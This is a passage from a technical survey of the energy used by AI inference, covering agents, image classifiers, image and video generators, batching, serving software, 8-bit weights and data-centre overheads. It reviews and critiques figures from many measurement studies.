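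The benchmark did not score the answers, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning was worth the energy, though it probably wasn't for a simple question such as the capital of France.

### Agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching files or running tests, and adds the results to the next call. One user instruction can lead to dozens of calls, so "energy per prompt" could mean the energy of one call or of the whole task.

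An agent's input grows with every call because it includes the history of earlier calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens of new material and producing 300 tokens of output. The model writes 15,000 tokens, but the inputs add up to about 2.9 million, most of them repeated. If the server keeps the KV cache between calls, prefill has to process only the 100,000 tokens of new material, but the model still has to read the whole cached history for every output token.

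*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) fits the measured GPU energy of each coding-agent call to three counts: new input tokens, input tokens already in the cache, and output tokens. An output token used 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as an input token of either kind. Output can therefore account for most of the energy even when the input is much longer. According to *AgentStop* (2026), input is often about ten times as long as output when agents gather information.

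When an agent runs tools, the GPU also uses energy while it waits. *Where Does the Energy Go?* describes coding runs in which GPU power rose to about 800 W while the model was generating and fell to about 150 W while tools ran. Each successive turn tended to use more energy, mainly because it took longer. Adding up separately measured prompts would miss the energy used while waiting, which a total for the task should include.

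Only estimates exist for the energy use of hosted agents. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) used published figures for a typical chatbot query to estimate the energy per token for each type of token, then applied those estimates to his own records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hunner (2026) reports the result as about 1,300 Wh a day, and Willison (2026) gives it as the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries.

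In a passage quoted in *the real energy use of agentic ai*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that his own use of Claude Code over eight weeks took about 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, or about 3 kWh a day, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh for the whole period. Fast Company Middle East reports that his median prompt used 150 kilowatt-hours, 600 times as much as a chatbot query. The unit must be watt-hours, since 600 queries at 0.24 Wh each come to 144 Wh. Hausfather knew how many tokens he had used, but had to assume the energy per token.

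## Energy per image: vision models

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A model's accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its top-scoring category is correct.

Software first crops or shrinks each photograph to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. The GPU then runs the model once to produce 1,000 scores. Because the input and output sizes are fixed, a given classifier does the same arithmetic for every photograph. Researchers can feed it random numbers instead of photographs without changing the energy much.

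Generating a picture takes far more computation, because an image generator runs its main network dozens of times. A model that answers questions about a picture is a language model with the picture in its prompt, so its energy use again depends on the length of the answer.

### Estimates from operation counts

Because a classifier's arithmetic is fixed, it is tempting to calculate the energy instead of measuring it. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, did this for dozens of models, using

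energy per image = operations per image ÷ operations per joule

A GPU's operations per joule are its operations per second divided by its power in watts. An A100 running at its rated speed and 250 W performs about 1.25 trillion operations per joule. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, needs about 7.6 billion operations per image, so the formula gives 0.006 J per image.

Real programs don't reach the rated speed. In NVIDIA test results that Desislavov and colleagues collected, an A100 classified about 3,200 images per second with ResNet. At 250 W, that would be 0.08 J per image, 13 times the estimate based on the rated speed. They therefore adjusted the ratings of recent GPUs to fit such tests. They also used the typical GPU efficiency of each model's release year, so their trend reflects changes in both models and hardware.

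| Model | Year | ImageNet accuracy | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 1.4 billion |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 1.4 billion |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 | 84.3% | 74 billion |
| ViT-G/14 | 2021 | 90.5% | 5,270 billion |

They concluded that the energy of the most accurate models was growing exponentially, while models in general use could keep improving at nearly constant energy. They acknowledged that measuring each model would be more precise.

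### Measuring 1,200 classifiers

Three years later, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024) measured the energy use of 1,200 ImageNet classifiers. The same researchers had earlier tested NVIDIA's power sensors, and they followed their own advice about long runs.

The models came from timm, a public library of pretrained vision models. The team ran them on an A100 and an H100, using both PyTorch, which is common in research, and TensorRT, which NVIDIA designed to make finished models run faster. In each of the four setups, they started with one image at a time and doubled the batch size until the GPU's memory was full. After a warm-up, each measured run lasted more than 10 seconds and included more than 13 repetitions, while nvidia-smi recorded the power. They then compared the models, each at its most efficient batch size.

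At those batch sizes on the A100, every model drew close to the GPU's maximum power, so energy per image is roughly the power limit divided by the number of images processed per second. A model that classifies 2,500 images per second at 250 W uses 0.1 J per image. This calculation doesn't work for language models that draw much less than the maximum power during decode.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the calculation using operation counts, and the results were about three times too low on average and nearly 40 times too low for some models. Because the error varied so much, it affected comparisons between models. Operation counts were still a fair guide to measured energy, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.66 for parameter counts. But they can't account for the effect of software such as TensorRT, which cut the energy of the same models about fourfold on average.

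These measurements cover only the GPU. They use random inputs, so they also leave out the work of loading and resizing photographs. A real service can't always fill its batches. In *Batching for Green AI*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) simulated a stream of requests to five classifiers on a GTX 1080, an older consumer card, and included the energy the card used while waiting. With 16 to 64 images arriving per second, waiting for a full batch delayed some answers by 1 to 15 seconds. Larger batches generally saved energy for AlexNet and ConvNeXt, made no difference for ShuffleNetV2 and increased energy use for DenseNet.

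### Scoring accuracy against energy

The simplest efficiency score is accuracy divided by energy, but it favours useless models. As Yang and colleagues point out, a program that always answers "goldfish" would be right for 0.1 percent of ImageNet photographs and use almost no energy. They suggest applying this ratio only to models above a minimum accuracy. They also propose a second score:

score = 100 − (W × E ÷ N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))

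Here A is the accuracy in percent, E is the energy per image, N is the energy of the most demanding model, and W is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of energy. In the formula as printed, E ÷ N is never more than 1, while 100 − A can be close to 100, so energy would barely affect the result unless E ÷ N is also a percentage.

Assuming that it is, and with W at 0.5, a model with 87 percent accuracy and 1 percent of the maximum energy scores 93. A model with 90 percent accuracy and 10 percent of the maximum scores 90, as does one with 80 percent accuracy and 0.1 percent of the maximum, although the second uses a hundredth of the energy. The score heavily penalises the models that use the most energy but barely distinguishes between those that use less.

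### Is the increase double-exponential?

The measured energies spanned a factor of about 10,000. The middle column gives the approximate accuracy that Yang and colleagues report at each level. The last column is a curve of the type they used, drawn here through the first three figures:

| Energy relative to the lowest | Accuracy | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 87% | 87% |
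| 1,000 | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 | about 90% | 94% |

Each tenfold increase in energy adds fewer percentage points of accuracy than the last, so energy grows faster than exponentially with accuracy. The team therefore fitted a curve in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of energy. This makes energy "double-exponential" in accuracy, an exponential of an exponential. Extended to 100 percent accuracy, the curve gives 207 MWh for a single image, enough to run their H100 at full power for 76 years.

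The data clearly show shrinking returns, but they don't establish this curve. The team fitted it to only one setup, TensorRT on the H100, and only to models that no other model beat on both accuracy and energy. This selection excludes models that use ten times the energy for no gain in accuracy, so the flat last step did not influence the fit. A curve that levels off just above 90 percent would fit the table at least as well, and it would mean that no amount of energy could reach 100 percent. Such a ceiling is plausible because some ImageNet photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels.

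The 207 MWh figure is also extremely sensitive to the fit. The curve in the table reaches 100 percent after about seven tenfold increases. Even if the most demanding model used 100 J per image, the curve would reach 100 percent at about 40 Wh, five million times less than 207 MWh.

Desislavov and colleagues give operation counts for NoisyStudent, a family of classifiers that all trained on the same extra images. The accuracy gained from more operations fell sharply at first and then much more slowly. An 11-fold increase in operations added 6.5 points of accuracy, the next 9-fold increase added 1.6 points, and a 14-fold increase after that added 1.5.

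Better designs, such as EfficientNet-B1, also reduce the energy needed for a given accuracy, so a curve drawn through existing models poorly predicts how much energy future models will need. Yang and colleagues found that newer models had extended the range at both ends but had made less progress in combining high accuracy with low energy.

### Ten tasks on one server

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, compared image and text tasks on the same machine, an Amazon cloud server with eight A100s. They tested 88 models on ten tasks. Each task had three datasets, with 1,000 inputs from each, and they repeated every run ten times. They processed one input at a time and used CodeCarbon to estimate the energy of the GPUs, CPU and memory. These are the averages for six of the tasks:

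| Task | Energy per 1,000 inputs | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.002 kWh | 7 J |
| Image classification | 0.007 kWh | 25 J |
| Object detection | 0.038 kWh | 137 J |
| Text generation | 0.047 kWh | 169 J |
| Image captioning | 0.063 kWh | 227 J |
| Image generation | 2.907 kWh | 10,465 J (2.9 Wh) |

The paper states that generating an image takes over 60 times as much energy as generating text, but the texts were only ten tokens long. At the same 17 J per token, a 600-token answer would use about as much energy as an image.

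Most of the 25 J per image for classification went to keeping the server running. A busy A100 needs roughly 0.1 J per image for ResNet-50, one of the eight classifiers tested. The 25 J includes the idle power of seven unused GPUs, and the one active GPU was underused because it processed images one at a time. The classifiers ranged from a small MobileNet to a vision transformer that needs over 100 times as many operations, yet the standard deviation of their energy use was only about 15 percent of the average. It would have been far larger if arithmetic had used most of the energy.

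The study is also known for finding that general-purpose models use much more energy than models trained for one task. Luccioni and colleagues made this comparison only for text, because they could not find a set of general models with a common design that also covered the image tasks. They had eight general models classify text, answer questions and summarise. In text classification, a small model trained for the task emitted 0.32 g of CO₂ equivalent per 1,000 queries, while Flan-T5-XL emitted 8 times as much (2.66 g) and BLOOMz-7B 15 times as much (4.67 g). Part of the gap comes from the general models' larger size. In question answering, the smallest general models emitted only about three times as much as a specialised model of similar size.

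The study reports carbon emissions alongside energy, and several of its charts show only emissions. The energy figures are safer to reuse, because the emissions figures don't match the paper's stated carbon intensity. The paper gives 297.6 g per kWh for the local electricity, but dividing its emissions by its energy use gives about 139 g per kWh for individual models and 237 g per kWh for the project total.

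### Generating an image

Most open-weight image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove some of it in each of a series of steps, guided by the text prompt. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, express the arithmetic for one image as

operations = text encoding + T × one denoising step + decoding into pixels

where T is the number of steps, typically 10 to 50. Even with ten steps, denoising accounts for over 90 percent of the total. Each step processes the whole picture at once, so arithmetic speed is the main limit, as in prefill, and energy rises almost in proportion to the number of operations.

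The user's settings have a large effect on energy use. On an A100, the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image used 0.051 Wh for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels in 10 steps. It used 3.58 Wh for 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 50 steps with guidance, an option that doubles the work per step to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. The larger job has 16 times the pixels, 5 times the steps and twice the work per step, or 160 times the work in all. It used only 70 times the energy, probably because small pictures leave much of the GPU idle. The paper also gives these results in joules and presents them as energy per image, but the joule figures are for 100 images.

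In *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) tested 17 image generators on an RTX 4090 with prompts ranging from a word or two to about 33 words. Neither the length nor the content of the prompt made a significant difference to the energy used per image.

The choice of model affected energy use far more, with medians ranging from 0.086 to 4.08 Wh per image. Lumina used the most energy and had the worst image-quality score, while Flash SD3 had the best score and used little energy. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision usually increased energy use, by up to 65 percent, and otherwise saved at most 12 percent.

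Doubling the image width and height from 512 to 1,024 pixels multiplied the energy by 4.75 for Lumina but left it unchanged for the PixArt models. The standard PixArt software generates images at about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by default and then resizes them, which is probably why smaller images didn't use less energy.

These figures don't all cover the same equipment. Luccioni and colleagues counted the energy used by all the GPUs in a server, plus its CPU and memory. Bertazzini and colleagues counted the GPU, CPU and memory of a workstation. Iyengar and colleagues counted only the GPU, minus its idle power. None of the three studies included data-centre cooling.

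Iyengar and colleagues also tested only models they could run themselves, which excludes hosted services such as Midjourney. They suggest that their method could extend to closed models, but an outsider would need to know the model's size and number of steps, which companies often keep private.

### Generating a video

In January 2026, Chung and colleagues measured seven image generators and five video generators at their default settings. Energy per image varied 20-fold, and model size predicted it poorly. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 denoising steps, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps.

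Generating one video used between 26 kJ (7 Wh) and 1.16 MJ (322 Wh) of GPU energy. HunyuanVideo used the most, about 9 kJ for each of the 129 frames in its roughly five-second 720p video. Wan 2.1, with 14 billion parameters, used about a quarter as much per video. CogVideoX 1.5 has only 5 billion parameters but used more than Wan, largely because its frames have 2.6 times as many pixels.

With the same limits on waiting time, the newer B200 used a median of 15 percent less energy than the H100 for images and 4 percent less for videos, compared with 35 percent less for language models.

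### Answering a question about an image

A model that answers questions about a picture first converts the picture into tokens, which become part of the prompt. Chung and colleagues compared text, image and video inputs for three model sizes in the Qwen 3 family. Each output token used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy with images as with text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as much with videos.

The extra tokens lengthen the prompt, but for the 8-billion-parameter model the main problem was the CPU. It has to cut pictures and video frames into tiles before the GPU can process them, and it could not do this fast enough to keep the batch full. The GPU had memory for more requests but was underused, so each token took more energy. With the same CPU, a faster GPU would be even more underused.

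These ratios are per token, not per answer, and they leave out the electricity that the CPU used to prepare the pictures.

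## Why the same prompt costs different amounts on different servers

The energy a prompt uses depends on how many other requests the GPU is handling, because all the requests in a batch share the energy of reading the model's weights.

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* gives the energy of single decode steps for Qwen2.5 7B on an H100, with 512-token prompts. A step used 2.66 J with one request in the batch and 9.15 J with 256. The energy rose almost in a straight line, so each extra request added about 0.025 J. The two middle rows here follow from that line:

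| Requests in the batch | Energy per step | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 J | 2.66 J |
| 16 | 3.0 J | 0.19 J |
| 64 | 4.3 J | 0.067 J |
| 256 | 9.15 J | 0.036 J |

At these rates, decoding a 200-token answer takes 532 J if the GPU has no other work and about 7 J in a batch of 256.

The fixed part of each step, about 2.6 J, is mostly used to read the weights. They fill about 15 GB, so that is 0.17 J per GB. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the fixed energy was 0.17 to 0.21 J per GB on H100s. It was 0.21 to 0.27 J per GB on the A800, a variant of the A100, and 0.25 to 0.28 J per GB on the RTX PRO 6000, a recent workstation GPU.

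These figures cover only the time when the GPU is executing a step. Verma measured the energy of whole runs of the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, using the same type of GPU and the same serving software, vLLM. The results for one request and for batches of 64 were about 1.4 to 1.5 times the values in the table.

### Where the savings end

With 16-bit weights, each request in the batch adds about one arithmetic operation per byte of weights read. The H100 model listed in *WattGPU* can do about 210 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. So beyond roughly 200 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and a larger batch saves little time. For the L4, a small data-centre GPU with slow memory, the same calculation gives about 400 requests.

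The energy that each request adds also limits how far batching can reduce the energy per token. In the H100 example, even an unlimited batch would lower it only from 0.036 J to 0.025 J.

Memory often runs out before larger batches stop helping, because every request needs its own KV cache. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder 30B-A3B on one B200 gained little from batches larger than about 512 requests. DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, was still gaining on eight B200s when its batch filled the memory. Larger batches reduced energy per token by a factor of three to five in their tests, far less than the 74-fold drop in the table, probably because their comparisons did not start from a single request.

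In TokenPowerBench, Niu and colleagues increased the batch from 32 to 1,024 requests on H100s, and energy per token fell by a factor of two to three. The steepest drop came before 256. For a 70B model it was only about 25 percent, whereas the step measurements for Qwen2.5 7B imply a threefold drop over the same range. Niu and colleagues counted the whole machine's energy, which may explain some of the difference.

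With older software, the energy savings from batching level off much sooner. In static batching, a fixed group of requests starts together, and the software pads the shorter prompts to match the longest. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B at 32-bit precision. Energy per real input token rose with batch size because the GPU was also processing the padding, and the savings in decode levelled off at about four requests per batch.

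Users also wait longer for each token in a large batch. An operator who promises fast replies may have to run smaller batches than the GPU could hold, which uses more energy per answer.

### Dividing the energy among overlapping requests

Chung and colleagues divide the energy a steadily loaded server uses among its responses in proportion to their output tokens. The result is a sound average for the workload, but it gives little information about how much energy any particular prompt uses.

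One way to judge such a rule is to compare it with the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a shared total among its contributors. A request's Shapley value is the energy it adds when it joins the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could join one by one. For eight requests, this takes 255 GPU runs, one for each possible group.

*JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 80 groups of eight requests on an A800. Dividing each group's energy in proportion to each request's total tokens, counting input and output equally, assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. The paper presents this as a check on the accounting that Chung and colleagues use, but Chung and colleagues count only output tokens, which divides the energy very differently.

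*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution*, a later paper from the same group, lists all eight requests of one batch, so it is possible to test the output-only rule on them. The batch ran on an H100 with Qwen2.5 7B. The "priced tokens" column counts an output token as five input tokens, as some API prices do, and the next column is calculated here:

| Request | By priced tokens | By output tokens only | Shapley value |
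|---|---|---|---|
| 987 tokens in, 413 out | 228 J | 322 J | 357 J |
| 4,157 in, 124 out | 356 J | 97 J | 127 J |
| 173 in, 110 out | 54 J | 86 J | 50 J |
| Energy charged to the wrong requests, all eight | 23% | 6% | |

Dividing the batch's energy among requests by output length works well here because 84 percent of that energy was the fixed energy of the batch's steps, and a request takes part in about as many steps as it has output tokens. In other workloads, the fixed share fell to as little as 11 percent. The rule would then assign too little energy to requests with long prompts. This is most likely in the full batches that Chung and colleagues measure.

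The same request also uses less energy in a larger batch. When the researchers served 32 requests first on their own and then as part of a batch of 256, the requests' fair shares of the energy fell to between 29 and 86 percent of their original values. Requests with long answers gained the most. The energy a prompt uses on a shared server therefore depends on what else is running.

### Serving software

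In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues measured how much the software affects energy use. On an RTX A6000, they compared vLLM with plain PyTorch and the Hugging Face Transformers library, which is commonly used in research.

They took request lengths from published records of real services. They sorted the requests into groups of similar input and output length, ran the largest batch from each group that fit in memory, and added up the energy.

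| Workload | Average input | Average output | Energy saved by vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT (short chats) | 257 tokens | 35 tokens | 73% |
| Azure conversation | 1,632 | 106 | 72% |
| Azure code | 2,511 | 23 | 38% |

vLLM wastes less memory on the cache, so it can run larger batches. The saving was smaller for code, probably because that work is mostly prefill, which keeps a GPU busy even with simple software.

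The 73 percent saving is relative to an unoptimised baseline that few large services would use. An operator running vLLM or similar software already has most of that saving. Niu and colleagues found a smaller gap on H100s, where vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40 percent less energy per token than the Transformers library.

Fernandez and colleagues also report that vLLM used 27 to 64 percent more energy than a theoretical ideal, in which the GPU does all the arithmetic at its rated speed and full power. This comparison is doubtful because the rating they used, 309.7 trillion operations per second, is for a special mode in which the GPU skips half of the weights. Ordinary arithmetic runs at half that speed at best, which doubles the energy of the ideal. vLLM would then have used less energy than the ideal on all three workloads, which is impossible, so the count of operations is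 probably too high as well. The 73 percent figure does not depend on the ideal, because it compares the two programs directly.

Some of the other savings they measured depended strongly on the GPU. Compiling the PyTorch program in advance saved 30 percent on an A100, 13 percent on an RTX 6000 Ada and 2 percent on an RTX A6000. Others depended on the batch size, such as those from speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This saved up to 29 percent for small batches but used 26 percent more energy with 128 requests, when the GPU had no spare capacity to process wrong predictions.

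Continuous batching also saved energy only when there were many requests. With few, the extra scheduling used more energy than it saved. Fernandez and colleagues think their test understates the savings, because requests from a single dataset vary less in length than those in real traffic.

Their workloads are short by current standards. They left out answers of more than 512 tokens, and the averages were far below that.

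### Newer GPUs, and more of them

Chung and colleagues tested 1,858 combinations of model, task, batch size and number of GPUs on H100s and B200s, all with current serving software. On B200s at their most efficient settings, language models used an average of 184 J (0.05 Wh) to reply in a conversation and 4,625 J (1.3 Wh) to reason through a science question.

Longer answers account for most of that gap, but energy per token also rises. Qwen 3 32B used about twice as much energy per token in problem solving, where memory limited the batch to 128 requests, as in conversation, where the batch was 512. With a batch of 128, conversation used 0.209 J per token, so the smaller batch raised energy per token by a factor of about 1.4, and the longer texts raised it by a further factor of 1.5.

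How the B200 and H100 compare on energy depends on how long users can wait for each token. Chung and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds per token and, for each limit, chose the most efficient setup on each GPU that met it. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent. The results ranged from 82 percent less energy to 53 percent more. The H100 compared best under the tightest limit, where several H100s working together could run a larger batch than one or two B200s.

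At a fixed batch size, adding GPUs increased energy per token in every comparison on B200s and in 93 percent of those on H100s. Samsi and colleagues had seen the same trend when they split LLaMA across up to 32 GPUs. But adding GPUs lowers energy per token when memory is the bottleneck. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B barely fits on one H100, which leaves room for a batch of only 64 requests. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68 percent below a single H100's. A B200 has enough memory for 3,072 requests, so a second B200 added only overhead.

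Niu and colleagues ran three very large models, Llama 3 405B, Falcon 180B and Qwen 480B, on 16 H100s and varied how many GPUs shared each layer. Splitting every layer across all 16 took the least energy. Giving different layers to different groups of GPUs left some idle while others worked.

It is hard to know how far this applies elsewhere, because the Llama setup was very slow. In the largest-batch test, it produced about 48 tokens per second with 16-bit weights. Sixteen H100s can read the 810 GB of weights almost 80 times a second, and each read produces one token for every request in the batch. If 48 is the total for the whole batch, the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for something other than the weights.

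The paper is also wrong to conclude that energy generally rises faster than the number of parameters. By its own figures, Llama 3 70B used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as Llama 3 1B, despite having about 70 times as many parameters.

### The same benchmarks on six platforms

Yang and Armour, who had both worked on the earlier tests of NVIDIA's power sensors, compared 86 models with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). They counted each reasoning mode as a separate configuration, which gave 134 configurations. The hardware ranged from an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, to a server with eight H100s.

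The researchers measured the GPUs' energy use while the models took seven benchmarks in subjects such as maths, science, coding and tool use. A constant queue of requests kept the batch full. They discarded the first 10 percent and last 15 percent of each run, when the batch was filling up or emptying. Their main figure is the energy of one pass through a benchmark, averaged over the seven, rather than energy per token, so a model that writes ten times as much to reach the same answer gets a correspondingly higher figure.

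Token count alone would have been a poor substitute for measuring energy, since ranking models by it put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order. On the RTX 5090, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed 23-fold. The 12B model's weights take up most of that GPU's 32 GB of memory, so a small batch size probably explains much of the gap.

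Many models used far more energy than others that scored at least as well. Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning on used 1,307 Wh per benchmark pass and scored 77.6, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning off used 49 Wh and scored 79.5.

Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, across 44 comparisons of the same model on the same hardware. This is a better estimate of reasoning's effect than the factor of 25 from Chung and colleagues, who compared science questions with casual conversation. Scores rose by a median of 4.5 points out of 100 with reasoning on, but fell in eight of the 44 comparisons. Some of those drops came from the limits on answer length, which were at most 32,000 tokens. With reasoning on, 17 percent of answers reached the limit, compared with 3 percent with it off.

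Very long answers use more energy per token as they go on. In tests with higher output limits, the end of the longest outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000 tokens. The caches for these outputs filled the memory, so the server could run only 19 to 37 percent as many requests at once. GPU power fell much less, to between 78 and 94 percent of its initial level.

To compare hardware, Yang and Armour ran one set of models on four platforms:

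| Platform | GPU energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|
| Two RTX A6000s | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 |
| GH200 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| GB10 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The ranges reflect different weight formats. The models ranked in almost the same order on every GPU, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the RTX PRO 6000 and each of the others.

The figure for the GB10, the chip in a small desktop computer, is low partly because its sensor reading leaves out the memory, which the readings for ordinary graphics cards include. For the whole chip package, the GB10 used about the same energy as the RTX PRO 6000 (1.03 times as much).

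Yang and Armour also ran two models that were too large for the GH200's GPU memory, keeping 57 percent of one model's weights and 91 percent of the other's in ordinary memory. The models used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as Yang and Armour would expect from similar models that fit. This supports the suspicion that MELODI's 70B figures are high because the models did not fit on the GPUs.

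### Eight-bit weights

FP8, an 8-bit format for quantised weights, halves the data compared with the usual 16 bits, and recent GPUs can also do arithmetic faster in it.

Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and FP8 versions released by the models' developers. The FP8 versions used 27 percent less energy on average, and the median score changed by only 0.15 points. The saving was 31 percent on the RTX PRO 6000, 21 percent on the eight H100s and 16 percent on the RTX 5090. Niu and colleagues found a saving of about 30 percent for Llama 3 405B.

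Chung and colleagues found that it depends on the batch:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

FP8 adds work because the GPU has to convert and rescale numbers. A small batch doesn't involve enough arithmetic for FP8's savings to make up for that extra work.

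The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and Armour kept their servers full, so their results are best compared with the bottom row. Chung and colleagues also compared the formats at equal batch sizes, while Yang and Armour let the server use the memory that FP8 frees to take on more requests. This probably explains why Yang and Armour found a larger saving. Someone running a model for a single user may not get either saving.

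### Predicting energy on an untested GPU

Nobody can meter every model on every GPU, so several groups have tried to predict energy use. Wilkins, Keshav and Mortier (2024), in *Offline Energy-Optimal LLM Serving*, fitted energy formulas to several language models on one system with GPUs and CPUs. Such a formula needs new measurements for each new system. Caravaca and colleagues tested their predictor on a new model but not on a new GPU.

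*WattGPU* attempts the harder task using only published specifications, such as a GPU's memory speed and a model's number of layers. The training data come from Watt Counts, the same group's 2026 dataset of more than 5,000 experiments on 50 language models and 10 NVIDIA GPUs. *WattGPU* uses 42 of the models and eight data-centre GPUs. The researchers left out one GPU at a time, trained on the other seven, and predicted the results for the missing one.

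The table gives the median error for the missing GPU. "Batch" means all requests were available at the start, and "server" means they arrived at random times. The simple rules estimate power as a fixed percentage of the GPU's maximum and time per token as the time needed to read the weights.

| Prediction | WattGPU | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average power, batch | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Average power, server | 13.5% | 26.0% |
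| Time per token, batch | 24.9% | 80.2% |
| Time per token, server | 8.5% | 29.6% |

The 3.4 percent error is less impressive than it looks. A GPU with a full batch runs close to its maximum power, so an estimate that simply assumed maximum power was off by only 4.4 percent.

Energy per token in a batch is power multiplied by time per token, so an error in the predicted time causes an error in the predicted energy. Half of the energy predictions for an unseen GPU would be off by more than roughly a quarter. In the server tests, multiplying predicted power by predicted time does not give energy per token, because the average power includes periods when the GPU was idle.

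Those periods were long because the two server tests used request rates of only 0.017 and 0.33, presumably per second, which would mean one request a minute and one every three seconds. Even the busier test is a light load for a data-centre GPU, so the power a GPU draws while idle matters more than its efficiency while working. An A30, with a maximum of 165 W, drew up to 43 percent less power than an H100 when running Llama 3.1 8B for a few users. Across all the Watt Counts data, the group found that choosing a better GPU could save up to 70 percent of the energy in server tests but only up to 20 percent in batch tests.

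WattGPU is therefore useful for choosing between GPUs for a small service. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, quantised weights or models split across several GPUs, and its largest model has 27 billion parameters. Most large commercial services fall outside at least one of those limits.

### What carries over to another server

Models rank similarly by energy use on different GPUs, as long as the servers are similarly busy. Ratios between two ways of running the same model are also similar across GPUs. For example, Yang and Armour detected no difference between platforms in how much energy reasoning added. On every NVIDIA GPU in these studies, longer answers use more energy, and larger batches use less energy per token until the GPU reaches the limit of its memory or computing capacity.

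Changing a server's load can change how models rank by energy use. Yang and Armour ran seven configurations on eight H100s one request at a time and compared them with the full-batch results. Energy per token was on average 6.6 times as high with single requests, but the factor ranged from 2.9 to 18.5. Two models that use equal energy on single requests could therefore differ sixfold on a busy server. The best choice of GPU and the effect of FP8 also change with the load.

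Energy figures in joules measured on one platform do not apply to another. The same models used up to four times as much energy on one platform as on another, even with full batches and the same software. Other types of chip could differ more. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* notes that researchers have tested most energy-saving methods on a narrow range of hardware, mainly NVIDIA GPUs.

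An energy figure for a 70B model should therefore come with its test conditions. In Yang and Armour's tests from October 2026, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B used 33 J of GPU energy per output token when running one maths or coding problem at a time on eight H100s with 16-bit weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 9,900 J, or 2.75 Wh. The 33 J figure is plausible, since reading the model's 141 GB of weights once, at 0.17 to 0.21 J per GB, takes 24 to 30 J.

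With a full batch, the range of factors puts the same model between 1.8 and 11 J per token, or 0.15 to 0.95 Wh for 300 tokens. Those batches contained long reasoning answers with large caches. Short conversations have smaller caches, so more requests would fit in a batch. In a batch of 256, reading the weights would use only about 0.1 J per token, not counting the energy each request adds for its own arithmetic and cache.

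## What a GPU reading leaves out of the data centre's electricity

A GPU's sensor measures only the electricity used by the GPU. A data centre also uses electricity for the rest of each server, the network, idle machines kept ready for traffic, and cooling. The equipment included in an energy figure is called its system boundary. Two accurate figures for the same prompt can differ by a factor of two or more if they use different boundaries.

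Chung and colleagues estimate that accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) draw 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, cite earlier work that puts GPUs at about 60 percent of the power of a multi-GPU server but 41 percent of the power of a whole AI cluster. Based on these shares, a GPU reading would have to be multiplied by 1.4 to 2.4 to cover the whole facility.

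### From the GPU to the building

A server's CPU receives the request, converts text or pictures into a form the model can use, and schedules the GPU's work. The power this takes depends on the task. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that while a Gemma model on a Jetson board processed a picture, the GPU drew 29.7 W and the CPU 8.1 W. A GPU reading would have missed about a fifth of their combined power, but the study meters the board's main power input, which covers both.

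Network switches and storage machines outside the server also use electricity, as do the building's power conversion and cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the data centre's total energy to that of its computing equipment, accounts for the building's use. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour that goes into the computing equipment. A server's own fans and power supply count as computing equipment, although they do cooling and power conversion. Replacing the fans with liquid cooling can therefore raise the PUE even if total electricity use falls.

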